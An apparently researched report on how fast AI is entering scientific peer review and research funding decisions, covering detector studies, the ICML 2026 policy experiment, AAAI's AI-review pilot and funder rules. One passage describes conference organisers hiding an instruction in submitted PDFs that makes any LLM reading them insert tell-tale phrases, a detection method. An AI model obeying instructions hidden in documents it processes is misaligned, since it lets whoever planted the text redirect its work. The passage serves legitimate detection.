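# Forecasting how fast AI will enter scientific peer review and research funding decisions

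## What counts as AI entering a scientific evaluation or a funding decision?

Peer review is the practice by which researchers judge one another's work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to give a paper or grant proposal to a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, and have it write a summary, a review or a score. Some reviewers do this on their own initiative, and some conferences and funders have begun to run AI systems themselves. How fast AI will enter peer review depends a good deal on which uses are counted. Correcting a reviewer's grammar with a chatbot and rejecting a grant application with a program are both called AI in peer review, but there is little reason to expect them to spread at the same speed.

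### Judging a paper

At a journal, an editor first rejects manuscripts that are plainly unsuitable. The rest go to outside experts, usually at least two, who write reports and advise the editor to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. The editor makes the final decision, as the publisher Taylor & Francis tells its editors in *An editor’s guide to the peer review process*.

In computer science, the big annual conferences do much of the work of journals. They judge thousands of papers on one schedule, so they split the editor's job among several ranks. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting and recruited over 28,000 people to judge them. Reviewers write reports and give ratings, and the senior committee members and area chairs above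 them compare the reports and recommend a decision. The conference rejects weak papers after a first phase with at least two human reviews. The rest get further reviews, their authors reply, and reviewers and chairs discuss them before the final decision. The organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, told their area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that the way they weigh the reviews "largely determines our program".

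### Judging a grant application

Researchers apply for grants to fund work that has not yet been done, and their applications compete for a limited budget. The funder's staff check that each application is complete and eligible. Experts then assess the science in written reviews, a panel meeting or both, and the funder's staff and board decide what to fund.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, describes its two levels of review in *2.4 The Peer Review Process*, part of its grants policy. Before the first level, according to Vanderbilt University, a central office checks the application for completeness and assigns it to an institute and to a "study section", a panel of scientists who know the field. Panel members score it from 1 (best) to 9. NIH then multiplies the mean score by ten, so a mean of 2.3 becomes 23, according to the University of Arizona.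 At the second level, an advisory council of scientists and members of the public weighs the score against the institute's priorities and the views of its programme staff. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the council must recommend an application before it can be funded, but the institute makes the final decision.

This work takes many people. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 forced NIH to cancel 379 panel meetings, which would have brought together more than 15,000 reviewers for 27,000 applications, according to the slides of Reed (2026), *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*. That is about 40 reviewers and 70 applications per meeting. To catch up, NIH had its panels discuss fewer applications, and it has extended this practice through the October 2026 round, as the biologists' federation FASEB reported in its *Washington Update* (2026). Deciding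 which applications get full attention is called triage, and funders did it long before anyone proposed giving the job to a machine.

### What an LLM does with a submitted text

Software first converts the PDF into a form the model can process and adds an instruction, such as "list the weaknesses of this paper". The model then uses patterns from its training text and the document itself to predict a likely next word, or piece of a word, adds it, and repeats until the review is finished. Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025), in *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, class a tool that writes synthetic peer reviews among the systems with an element of chance in their output, so the same proposal may get a somewhat different report on a second run. They also note that simpler and cheaper methods often suit a funder's routine jobs better, so "AI" at a funder need not mean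 an LLM.

An LLM processes all the text in a file, including words a human reader would not notice. In 2026, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this to detect LLM-generated reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how they hid an instruction in each submitted PDF telling any LLM to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. A review containing both phrases was very probably generated by an LLM.

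A system that a conference builds for itself does more than answer one prompt. The AAAI system that Biswas and colleagues describe made five passes over each paper, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar each.

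### Five levels of use

The share of the judgement that passes to AI is what matters for a forecast. The five levels below cover the range, each with an invented example.

1. Administrative support. A funder's software reads 800 abstracts and proposes three reviewers for each, and a member of staff approves the list.
2. A reviewer's own use. A reviewer asks a chatbot what a statistical term in a manuscript means, writes a report and has the chatbot smooth the English.
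3. Official AI text shown to human deciders. A journal attaches a labelled AI report, without a score, to every manuscript, and the editor reads it beside two human reports.
4. AI screening or scores with a human check. A foundation's model scores 2,000 applications, and a programme officer looks through the lowest 500 before rejecting any.
5. AI decisions without a human check. A travel-grant scheme pays or refuses according to the model's score, and nobody reads the application before the email goes out.

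The AAAI pilot is at level 3. AAAI told its reviewers that the AI review would carry no rating or recommendation and that humans alone would decide which papers went forward. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, treats the pilot as a step up in authority, from private help for reviewers to a place in the conference's official record.

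*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) proposes another scale, modelled on the levels of self-driving cars. Its four roles are a tool for authors, a tool for reviewers, a supporting reviewer and full automation, with a "role 3.5" for a supporting reviewer that also gives ratings. The last three roles correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 5 in this report, and role 3.5 to level 4. The five levels leave out the first role because authors check drafts with AI before any evaluation starts. The paper's scale leaves out administrative support, which matters a lot at funders.

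A level is also different from a stage. *When AI reviews science* (2026) divides a paper's path into desk screening, in-depth review and the synthesis of the reviews, and a journal could allow AI at any of these stages, at almost any level.

An eligibility check can be administrative support or screening, depending on why it rejects an application. Software that rejects an application for exceeding the budget cap applies a rule that the funder wrote and belongs at level 1, while software that rejects it because the idea looks weak belongs at level 4. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that the old division of labour, in which staff handle administration and peers judge content, might still mark where AI use is legitimate. More than 40 funder representatives brought together by DORA (2026), a campaign for better research assessment, drew a similar line between low-risk administrative use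 and high-risk evaluative use. The distinction is imperfect, because software that matches reviewers to proposals affects who judges them, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that this may alter an applicant's chances.

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in whether a person confirms the AI's decision, and this difference matters under European law. Newman-Griffis and colleagues point to the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. A programme officer who clicks "confirm" 500 times in an hour formally satisfies level 4. A stricter test is whether the officer opened the application and had the power to overrule the score.

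### Official and unofficial use

Use is official when the journal, conference or funder runs the AI itself or expressly permits it, and unofficial when individual reviewers use it without permission or against the rules. AI at levels 3 to 5 is official almost by definition, since the institution has to install it. Level 2 includes both kinds of use.

For 2026, ICML gave each reviewer one of two policies. Policy A forbids LLMs, apart from those built into web search and spell-checkers. Policy B lets a reviewer ask a privacy-compliant LLM to explain a concept in the paper, find related work or polish the finished review, but not to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. A Policy B reviewer can therefore move from official to unofficial use between one question and the next. Agarwal and colleagues caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A but used an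 LLM anyway, in about 1% of all reviews. The hidden phrases used to detect them would mostly catch people who pasted in the whole PDF and copied out the answer, so the true number is surely higher.

Other conferences set different rules on AI use. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook bars reviewers from sharing submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs", which leaves open the use of sanctioned ones. NeurIPS has also designed an experiment in which consenting reviewers work with an LLM that logs every exchange. ICLR, another AI conference, has reviewers file an initial review written without AI so that its chairs can compare it with the final version.

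Anyone can look up official use of AI in public documents, such as a policy page or the text of a funding call. The only evidence of unofficial use comes from surveys, which depend on respondents being honest, and detection methods, which miss some users.

### Three measures of adoption

"Adoption" can mean the share of reviewers who use AI, the share of institutions that authorise it, or the share of decisions it changes. These shares can differ greatly.

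In an invented field, two of 20 conferences permit reviewers to use LLMs, so the authorisation share is 10%. One of the conferences receives 1,000 papers, and 1,000 reviewers write three reviews each, so every paper gets three. Half the reviewers use an LLM, so the reviewer share is 50%, and 1,500 of the 3,000 reviews involve one. Most of these reviewers want help with wording. In 30 reviews, each of a different paper, the LLM's comments change the reviewer's rating. For 25 of those papers, the other two reviews point the same way as before, and the area chair makes the same decision as without the LLM. The other five papers are close calls, and the changed rating changes the decision. AI has therefore changed five of the 1,000 decisions, or 0.5%.

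The share of reviewers who use LLMs can also understate AI's effect on decisions. Suppose that none of a funder's reviewers uses an LLM, but the funder's AI screen removes 400 of 2,000 applications, and staff working alone would have sent 100 of those 400 to full review. The screen has changed the triage decision on at least 5% of applications.

At AAAI, every paper in full review had an AI review attached. In a voluntary survey of reviewers and chairs, 13.8% of responses agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. A changed opinion does not necessarily change the decision, but small influences can add up. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR 2024 in which papers that received an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher, or 4.9 points higher for borderline papers. It is uncertain whether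 AI caused the difference, because the analysts inferred AI use from the text. If it did, roughly three in every hundred papers with such a review owed their acceptance to it.

Each measure has a problem. The reviewer share is hard to measure because people hardly notice some of the AI they use. Funders at the DORA meetings remarked that "use" is getting hard to define now that Microsoft Office includes AI features. The authorisation share counts a small foundation and NIH as one institution each, so it needs weighting by the number of applications. The decision share requires knowing what would have happened without AI, and human committees already disagree with one another. Jayaram and colleagues note that in 2021 NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of the decisions, compared with the 35% expected by chance. If a committee with AI and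 a committee without it disagreed on 25% of papers, AI might account for two of those percentage points. A better design assigns AI at random, and ICML has reserved the right to assign its two policies this way to compare outcomes.

### Turning the question into ones that events can settle

The question "Will AI enter peer review?" is too vague to have a definite answer. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example of asking whether the robotaxi firm Waymo will "expand" to London, which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, months apart. "Adopt" is just as vague. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, includes a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*: could a genuine clairvoyant tell you definitely whether the event happened? If a question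 fails, Metaculus advises breaking it into several specific ones. It also asks for defined terms, a date, an authoritative source and a fallback in case the source disappears.

Vague definitions can make a forecast hard to resolve. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat that needed an arbiter five years later because the parties had never settled what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant. Precise rules can also produce a misleading result. Another question asked whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the share of Metaculus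 questions that are annulled at about 8%. They also checked 100 questions from their own automated system and found that three had to be annulled for lack of data, one of them because of the same government shutdown that stopped meetings at NIH.

Under those rules the vague question becomes something like the following.

| Level or measure | Body | Event and date | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
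| Reviewer share, level 2 | Journals and conferences | More than half of researchers report using an LLM in their latest paper review, in a survey published in 2028 | The largest such survey with at least 1,000 respondents in three or more fields; void if there is none |
| Official use, level 2 | AI conferences | By 31 December 2028, at least two of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR let reviewers ask an LLM for a paper's weaknesses | The latest published reviewer rules |
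| Level 3 | AI conferences | By 31 December 2028, NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR attaches an official AI review to every main-track paper in full review | The conference's own announcement or report |
| Level 4 | Journals | By 31 December 2030, Elsevier, Springer Nature or Taylor & Francis uses AI scores for scientific merit to help select manuscripts for rejection without review | A public statement by the publisher |
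| Level 4 | Public funders | By 31 December 2030, NIH, UK Research and Innovation or the German Research Foundation uses AI merit scores in an open call to choose which applications get full review | Call documents, a funder's statement or an official audit |
| Level 5 | Public funders | By 31 December 2030, a national funder awards or refuses a grant on scientific merit although no person has read the application | A funder's statement, an official audit or a court ruling |
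| Decision share | Any | By 31 December 2030, a randomised test shows AI changing at least 5% of decisions, over and above the disagreement between unassisted committees | A published report of the test |

The wording "scientific merit" keeps budget caps and page limits out of levels 4 and 5. The questions about screening still have the missile problem, because if a publisher screened with AI without disclosing it, its question would resolve as "no". Audits and court rulings make this a little less likely for public funders. The table omits private foundations for the same reason. They publish less about how they choose, so a question about them might have a definite answer that nobody outside could check.

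## How much is AI already used in reviewing papers?

In machine learning, about half of reviewers now use an LLM at some point in their work. At one leading conference, a detection company judged a fifth of the reviews to be entirely AI-written. Detectors and surveys can produce very different estimates for the same conference.

### What detectors find

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, compiled a time series that starts before ChatGPT existed, using reviews from the ICLR conference and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each venue, they trained a classifier to label reviews as human or AI, using equal numbers of human reviews from 2021 and imitations written by an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They then ran both classifiers, unchanged, on later reviews.

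| Year | ICLR reviews labelled AI | Share | *Nature Communications* reviews labelled AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 of 1,937 | 0.10% | 0 of 348 | 0.00% |
| 2023 | 0 of 1,887 | 0.00% | 1 of 287 | 0.35% |
| 2024 | 133 of 1,818 | 7.32% | 8 of 460 | 1.74% |
| 2025 | 392 of 1,961 | 19.99% | 50 of 406 | 12.32% |

ICLR meets in spring and collects its reviews the previous autumn. The ICLR years are almost certainly conference years, because reviews from autumn 2023, when ChatGPT was a year old, are very unlikely to have produced a figure of zero. The 20% for 2025 therefore describes late 2024. Shen and Wang group *Nature Communications* reviews by calendar year, so the journal's 12% describes 2025 itself. That puts the journal about a year behind ICLR, a longer lag than the table first suggests.

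Reviewers wrote the ICLR reviews in the first two rows before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the classifier flagged only two of those 3,824. Such false alarms cannot explain the later rise.

Misses are a bigger problem. The classifier was trained on AI text from one LLM and one prompt, and it labels every review either "human" or "AI", even one that a person wrote and ChatGPT polished. *CoCoNUTS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose detectors on reviews that mixed human and AI work in several ways, and found that the detectors respond mainly to style. They tend to flag a human's review that an LLM has only polished, and to pass an AI review that a second LLM has reworded. In a biomedical test cited in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), detectors misclassified 82.8% of AI-written reviews as human. Shen and Wang's 20% is therefore probably too low as a measure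 of all AI use, though it could still be too high as a measure of reviews in which an LLM supplied the judgement.

An older estimate agrees reasonably well for the one cycle that both cover. Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of a whole body of text an LLM had substantially changed, rather than labeling individual reviews. Shen and Wang report that this estimate was 10.6% of sentences for ICLR 2024, whose reviewers wrote in autumn 2023, and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. Liang and colleagues found no significant sign of ChatGPT in reviews for Nature's journals.

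*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detection company Pangram classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews written for ICLR 2026 in autumn 2025, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. More than half of the reviews showed some sign of AI. Authors seem to have relied on AI less than reviewers did, since only 9% of the submitted papers had more than 50% AI content, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

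Pangram's 21% cannot safely be compared with the 20% for the previous cycle, because Pangram has a separate class for partly AI-written reviews and Shen and Wang's classifier does not. So the similar figures don't establish that growth has stopped. Running one detector over both cycles would show whether uptake is levelling off, which matters a great deal when fitting a curve to these figures. ICLR 2027, which took submissions in autumn 2026, will provide the next data point.

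ICLR's organisers used AI detectors more cautiously. They ran two on every review for 2026 and told area chairs only about reviews that both flagged as entirely LLM-written. They said they did not want to penalise reviewers who had used an LLM for the writing but whose judgements were sound.

*Nature* reported a survey of 1,600 academics in which more than half had used AI tools while reviewing manuscripts. The question was not limited to a particular review cycle, and someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses one for every report, so the share of reviews involving AI may be far below half.

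### The randomised experiment at ICML 2026

The best evidence on how AI use affects decisions comes from ICML 2026, where the organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to LLM rules. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran from the paper deadline in January 2026 to the decisions in April. ICML had banned LLMs in 2025, but for 2026 it offered the two policies described earlier, Policy A, which bans LLMs, and Policy B, which allows limited help. For 29% of the 23,918 main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred Policy B and half would accept either.

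The organisers randomly assigned both papers and reviewers. From the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted Policy B, they moved a random tenth (1,686) to the ban. They also took reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed Policy B, and randomly put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under Policy B. On 940 papers, at least one reviewer came from each group, which allows a direct comparison.

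The policy made almost no difference to outcomes. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under Policy B. Mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6, and reviewers' confidence barely differed. On the 940 shared papers, the average gap in scores between the two groups of reviewers was 0.002. Policy B produced longer reviews, by about 7% in the paper lottery. Area chairs also rated those reviews slightly higher, but half of that advantage disappeared after adjusting for length, and the reviewer lottery showed no such advantage.

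The experiment tested a ban that reviewers only partly followed. In a sample of reviews that Kim and colleagues ran through Pangram's detector, it labelled 59% as human-written on papers moved to the ban and 37% on papers left under Policy B. The ban thus changed how roughly 22 in every 100 reviews were written, and the comparison averages any effect of LLMs on those 22 over all 100. With only 1,686 papers in the smaller group, chance can also move the acceptance rate by about two percentage points. An effect as large as the 3.1-point gap at ICLR 2024 could easily have gone unnoticed.

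Equal acceptance rates also do not mean that the same papers got in. If LLM use had led to ten papers being accepted and ten others being rejected, the two rates would still match. The result is good evidence that allowing limited LLM help does not make reviewers noticeably more lenient or severe, but it does not measure the share of decisions that AI changes.

In July 2026, 1,486 reviewers and chairs answered an anonymous survey. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% reported using an LLM anyway. Under Policy B, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly disallows. They had used it to brainstorm feedback or questions (24.2%), draft part of the review (16.2%) or identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had checked a paper's technical correctness with an LLM, which Policy B did not explicitly allow or forbid. Reviewers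 who admitted questionable use often mentioned their workload or said they had not known what was allowed.

Of the reviewers who answered, 50.5% had used an LLM, as had 47% of the area chairs, to whom ICML had given no specific guidance. Those chairs mostly used it to polish their text or combine several reviews into one summary, so LLMs are already shaping some of the documents most closely tied to the decision.

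Estimates of how many reviewers broke the ban vary with the method. The phrases hidden in the PDFs flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, but they miss careful AI users. In the survey, 22.5% of respondents admitted breaking it. However, the survey left out reviewers whom the phrases had caught, and only about 7% of the committee answered, with award-winning reviewers overrepresented. Pangram's detector labelled about 52% of reviews on papers under the ban as human-written and the rest as containing some AI, but it may have picked up grammar checkers, which the ban permitted. The true rate probably lies between a fifth and a half.

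ICML punished a much smaller group, rejecting 497 papers whose authors had broken the ban as reviewers. Kim and colleagues count 398 such reviewers, while Agarwal and colleagues announced 506 in March.

Even so, the ban deterred many reviewers from using LLMs. Of the 609 who explained why they had not used one, 62% cited the rules, though many also gave other reasons. Only 12% said that reviewing is a job for humans regardless of what machines can do. A conference that lifts a ban can therefore expect LLM use to rise quickly. The rise would probably be smaller than the gap between 22.5% and 91.5%, because many of the reviewers under Policy B had asked for that policy.

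### Systems that conferences run themselves

The first official AI tools for reviewers gave advice on reviews they had already written. At ICLR 2025, an AI agent read reviews that people wrote in autumn 2024 and suggested improvements, which they were free to ignore. Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied more than 20,000 reviews in a randomised experiment and found that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators in a blinded comparison found them more informative. This is official use at level 2 of the five-level scale, since the AI wrote nothing that authors or chairs would read.

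AAAI went to level 3 a year later, with a pilot between August and November 2025. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls this the largest deployment to date. The 22,977 reviews cost under $23,000 in total, and OpenAI, a conference sponsor, donated the credits. Staff ran 30% of the papers through the main stages and inspected the output before processing the rest. People also reviewed the problems that an automated quality check had flagged.

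To test the system, the AAAI team altered published papers to plant weaknesses in each of the five areas that the system checks, then compared how many it and a simple LLM-written review caught. The full system caught about 21 more of every 100 planted weaknesses on average, according to a summary by OwnYourAI. This shows that the extra stages helped, but the benchmark did not compare the system with human reviewers or test it on flaws that nobody planted.

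The organisers compared AI and human reviews by sending a questionnaire with every review. They received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned an AI review. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The widest gaps were for spotting technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Opinions from volunteers measure satisfaction better than accuracy, and Biswas and colleagues warn of self-selection.

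In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) notes that the written comments named weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive length as the main faults. The AAAI team regards length as easy to fix, but teaching the system which issues matter most is still a research problem. Both faults would burden authors more at a journal, because journals usually require a reply to every comment, whereas AAAI did not make authors answer the AI review point by point. Li describes an AI producing more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. Journals may therefore be slower than conferences to adopt official AI reviews, or may exempt authors from answering them.

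Other venues are trying narrower designs. The NeurIPS 2026 experiment randomly assigns consenting reviewers, for each paper, to work alone, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and structured guidance. Authors must also consent, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. This design measures the effect of assistance more directly than the ICML experiment did, because the conference supplies the LLM and logs how reviewers use it. Some reviewers assigned to work alone may still use a chatbot, however. EMNLP 2026 is showing AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviews. According to Kim and colleagues, the journal TMLR has tested several AI reviewers on whether a paper's claims are sound and is deploying one.

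Authors can upload a draft to Google's Paper Assistant Tool before the review process starts and receive comments that reviewers and chairs cannot see. After a pilot at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, the tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers in January 2026, before the ICML deadline, according to ICML. NeurIPS followed, and then ICLR 2027, which gave each author one free run. ICLR (2026) reports that 94% of participants in the STOC pilot found the comments helpful, and that 31% of responding ICML authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of them. This matters for forecasting because the tool makes AI criticism familiar to thousands of authors, many of whom also review, without requiring conferences to change how they make decisions.

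### Support for official AI reviews

Among AAAI respondents, 53.9% called the AI reviews useful, 20.2% disagreed, and 61.5% expected such reviews to be useful in future. But in a survey by Rao and colleagues (2025), cited by Baumann and colleagues, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

The two surveys asked different people different questions. At AAAI, authors, reviewers and chairs judged an AI review they had just read, and authors were the most enthusiastic. The ICLR survey asked reviewers whether conferences should issue AI reviews at all, and ICLR had so far given them only the feedback agent. Someone could find an AI review useful and still not want a conference to issue one.

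In ICML's July 2026 survey of 1,457 people, nearly nine in ten of them reviewers, 53.9% favoured a pilot of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, 29.9% opposed it and the rest were unsure. Most supporters wanted authors to be able to opt in, and only 22.2% of all respondents wanted an AI review for every submission, which is what AAAI had provided. Opposition looks weaker than at ICLR, but the milder wording, a pilot with an opt-in, could explain much of the difference. Organisers who make official AI reviews optional will meet less resistance.

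### What the rules allow

Kim and colleagues compared the written rules for the 2025 and 2026 review cycles and sorted them into four groups, shown here with the main examples.

| What a reviewer may do with an LLM | Conferences | Journals and publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ICML 2025, CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026 | |
| Edit language | CHI and other conferences of the computing society ACM | *Nature*, *PNAS* |
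| Also get help with concepts or background | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review | TMLR |
| No particular use forbidden, but the reviewer must disclose it and answer for the result | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 | |

Rules in the same row can differ on confidentiality. ACM forbids reviewers from putting any of a paper's content into an LLM, while *Nature* allows it unless the tool is unsecured or public. *Nature Communications* is in the same publishing group as *Nature*, and the group's policy permits AI help with language only. The 12% of *Nature Communications* reviews that Shen and Wang's classifier flagged in 2025 could therefore include some by reviewers who followed the policy but polished their English heavily, and others by reviewers who let an LLM write the report. An editor cannot reliably tell the two apart from the text.

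ICML moved from banning reviewers' use of AI in 2025 to partly permitting it in 2026, but other changes have made rules stricter. ICLR still allows reviewers to use AI for 2027, with tighter conditions. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who edits any part of a review with an LLM must submit the exchanges with the LLM and the unassisted first version. ICLR suggests that reviewers skip the LLM and submit that first version. If the final review differs substantially from the first version, ICLR may reject every paper the reviewer has submitted.

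## How far have research funders let AI into their decisions?

Funders have been slower than conferences to let AI take part in decisions. The large public funders restrict how their reviewers may use chatbots, and one US agency has begun using an LLM to help its reviewers navigate proposals. Two smaller bodies went further and let a model reject applications. One, a Spanish foundation, has people check the model's choices. The other, a British research network, rejected half its applicants based on an AI triage, and in October 2026 it promised to redo the review.

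### Matching reviewers to proposals

A funder that receives 2,000 applications and wants three reviews of each must assign 6,000 reviews to people who know the subject. Matching software, which the Swiss National Science Foundation uses, compares the text of each proposal with the text of reviewers' papers. The simplest version counts words and scores similarity as the cosine of the angle between two lists of counts. Suppose a proposal uses "enzyme" three times, "membrane" once and "market" never, giving the list (3, 1, 0). One candidate reviewer's papers give (6, 2, 0), which points in the same direction, so the similarity is 1. Another candidate's papers give (0, 1, 4), and the similarity is about 0.08. Newer systems replace the counts with several hundred numbers from a language model, so a proposal about enzymes can also match a reviewer who writes about catalysts.

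Using AI to match proposals with reviewers is level 1 of the five-level scale. It is not very controversial, partly because its mistakes tend to get noticed. An expert who receives a proposal from the wrong field usually declines it, and the staff try someone else. Screening proposals provides no such feedback, because nobody learns what a rejected project would have achieved.

Advice to funders tends to put the boundary near this point. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), written for the UK's main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), recommends AI for the administrative stages of assessment and advises against it for peer review and final decisions. Its examples of administration are classifying applications and "pre-screening" them. "Pre-screening" is ambiguous, and a funder that starts by checking for missing forms could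 gradually move to screening out weak science under the same name.

The Pentagon plans to use AI to screen the academics it funds for ties to adversaries, chiefly China, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). The announcement followed a US watchdog's finding that two people were vetting 27,000 research awards for such ties. AI appeals partly because so few people could check hardly any of those awards themselves. Former intelligence officials and academics warned that AI could confuse the timing and nature of a research partnership unless people remain the final judges. A researcher could lose a grant through this screening regardless of the quality of the science.

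### What reviewers may do on their own

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, issued the most explicit rules in March 2026. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026) sets out two principles: non-delegation, which bars reviewers from asking AI to understand or evaluate a proposal, and confidentiality, which bars them from sending any part of it to an outside AI system.

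| What the reviewer wants to do | ERC's answer | Principle at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Upload part of a proposal to ChatGPT | No | Confidentiality |
| Check the proposal's bibliography with an online AI search tool | No | Confidentiality |
| Have a model on the reviewer's own computer summarise the proposal, to save time | No | Non-delegation |
| Have a private tool assess the method or the novelty | No | Non-delegation |
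| Have AI expand the reviewer's bullet points into paragraphs | Only with a secure tool, and only if it adds no new judgement | Both |
| Polish or translate the finished review | Yes, if the AI receives no personal data or proposal text and supplies no arguments | Both |
| Search for information on the proposal's topic | Yes | Neither |

Bans based on confidentiality will probably be easier to relax than bans on delegating review. A funder can remove most of the confidentiality problem by approving a model that runs inside its own secure system. The ERC's non-delegation rule would still apply, because it forbids AI summaries even when no data leave the reviewer's computer. To relax that rule, the ERC would have to change its view of what reviewing is.

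The main US funders wrote their rules earlier and based them more on confidentiality. In June 2023 NIH prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, saying that uploading an application breaches its confidentiality. In December 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research in most non-medical fields, told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. In Britain, UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* bars reviewers and panel members from using generative AI in their assessments. Applicants may use it to translate, shorten or improve their text and need not disclose such minimal use.

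Compliance with LLM bans is much harder to measure among grant reviewers than among conference reviewers. ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can run a detector over them, but funders keep theirs confidential. The closest evidence is the ICML survey, in which 22.5% of reviewers under a ban admitted using an LLM. Grant reviewers differ from ICML's in age, field and habits, so their rate could be much higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

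### AI summaries for human reviewers

Bans like these bind reviewers but do not stop an agency from running AI itself. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US agency that pays for high-risk medical research, has started to do so in a programme called IGoR. Granted AI's *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal* describes a pilot in which an LLM reads the short "solution summary" that an applicant submits and produces structured notes. Human reviewers use the notes to navigate the document and see which claims deserve a closer look. ARPA-H did not say that AI would score or rank applicants.

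Granted AI, a vendor in the grants business, presents ARPA-H's pilot as the first time a US agency has officially disclosed that an LLM will process confidential proposals. It also presents the pilot as weakening the federal rules, which is an exaggeration. ARPA-H makes its own decisions about its programmes, and restrictions on what NIH or NSF reviewers may upload are compatible with an agency processing proposals in a system it controls.

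The pilot belongs at the lighter end of level 3. The AAAI conference attached a full AI review to each paper, with criticisms that a chair could adopt. ARPA-H's notes contain no such judgments, but they can still affect a reviewer's verdict. If the LLM picks out four claims for attention and the proposal's fatal flaw is in a fifth, a hurried reviewer may miss it. A reviewer who reads the whole document before the notes runs much less of this risk, but also saves much less time. The ERC would forbid its reviewers to use this kind of help because it considers understanding the proposal in full a core part of the job.

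### Screening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona is the clearest case of a funder at level 4, where AI screens applications and people check the result. It funds biomedical research, and its reviewers had complained about immature proposals, so it piloted models that look for such proposals before peer review and suggest removing them. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* describes the pilot. The foundation then decided to use AI screening systematically, with added safeguards.

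The system combines three algorithms that the foundation trained on successful past applications, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a *Nature* news report. This sort of training teaches a model which features of a text went with success in earlier rounds, and the model uses them to estimate how likely a new proposal is to succeed. It has no independent measure of scientific quality, so if past panels were wary of unusual ideas, it will learn to rate such ideas lower, even if nobody at the foundation intends this.

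In the 2025 round the foundation received 714 applications, and the system flagged 122 of them (17%) as having a low chance of success. Two people then looked at the flagged proposals and reinstated 46, leaving 76 rejected (11% of all applications). The other 638 went to specialist reviewers, and 34 received funding.

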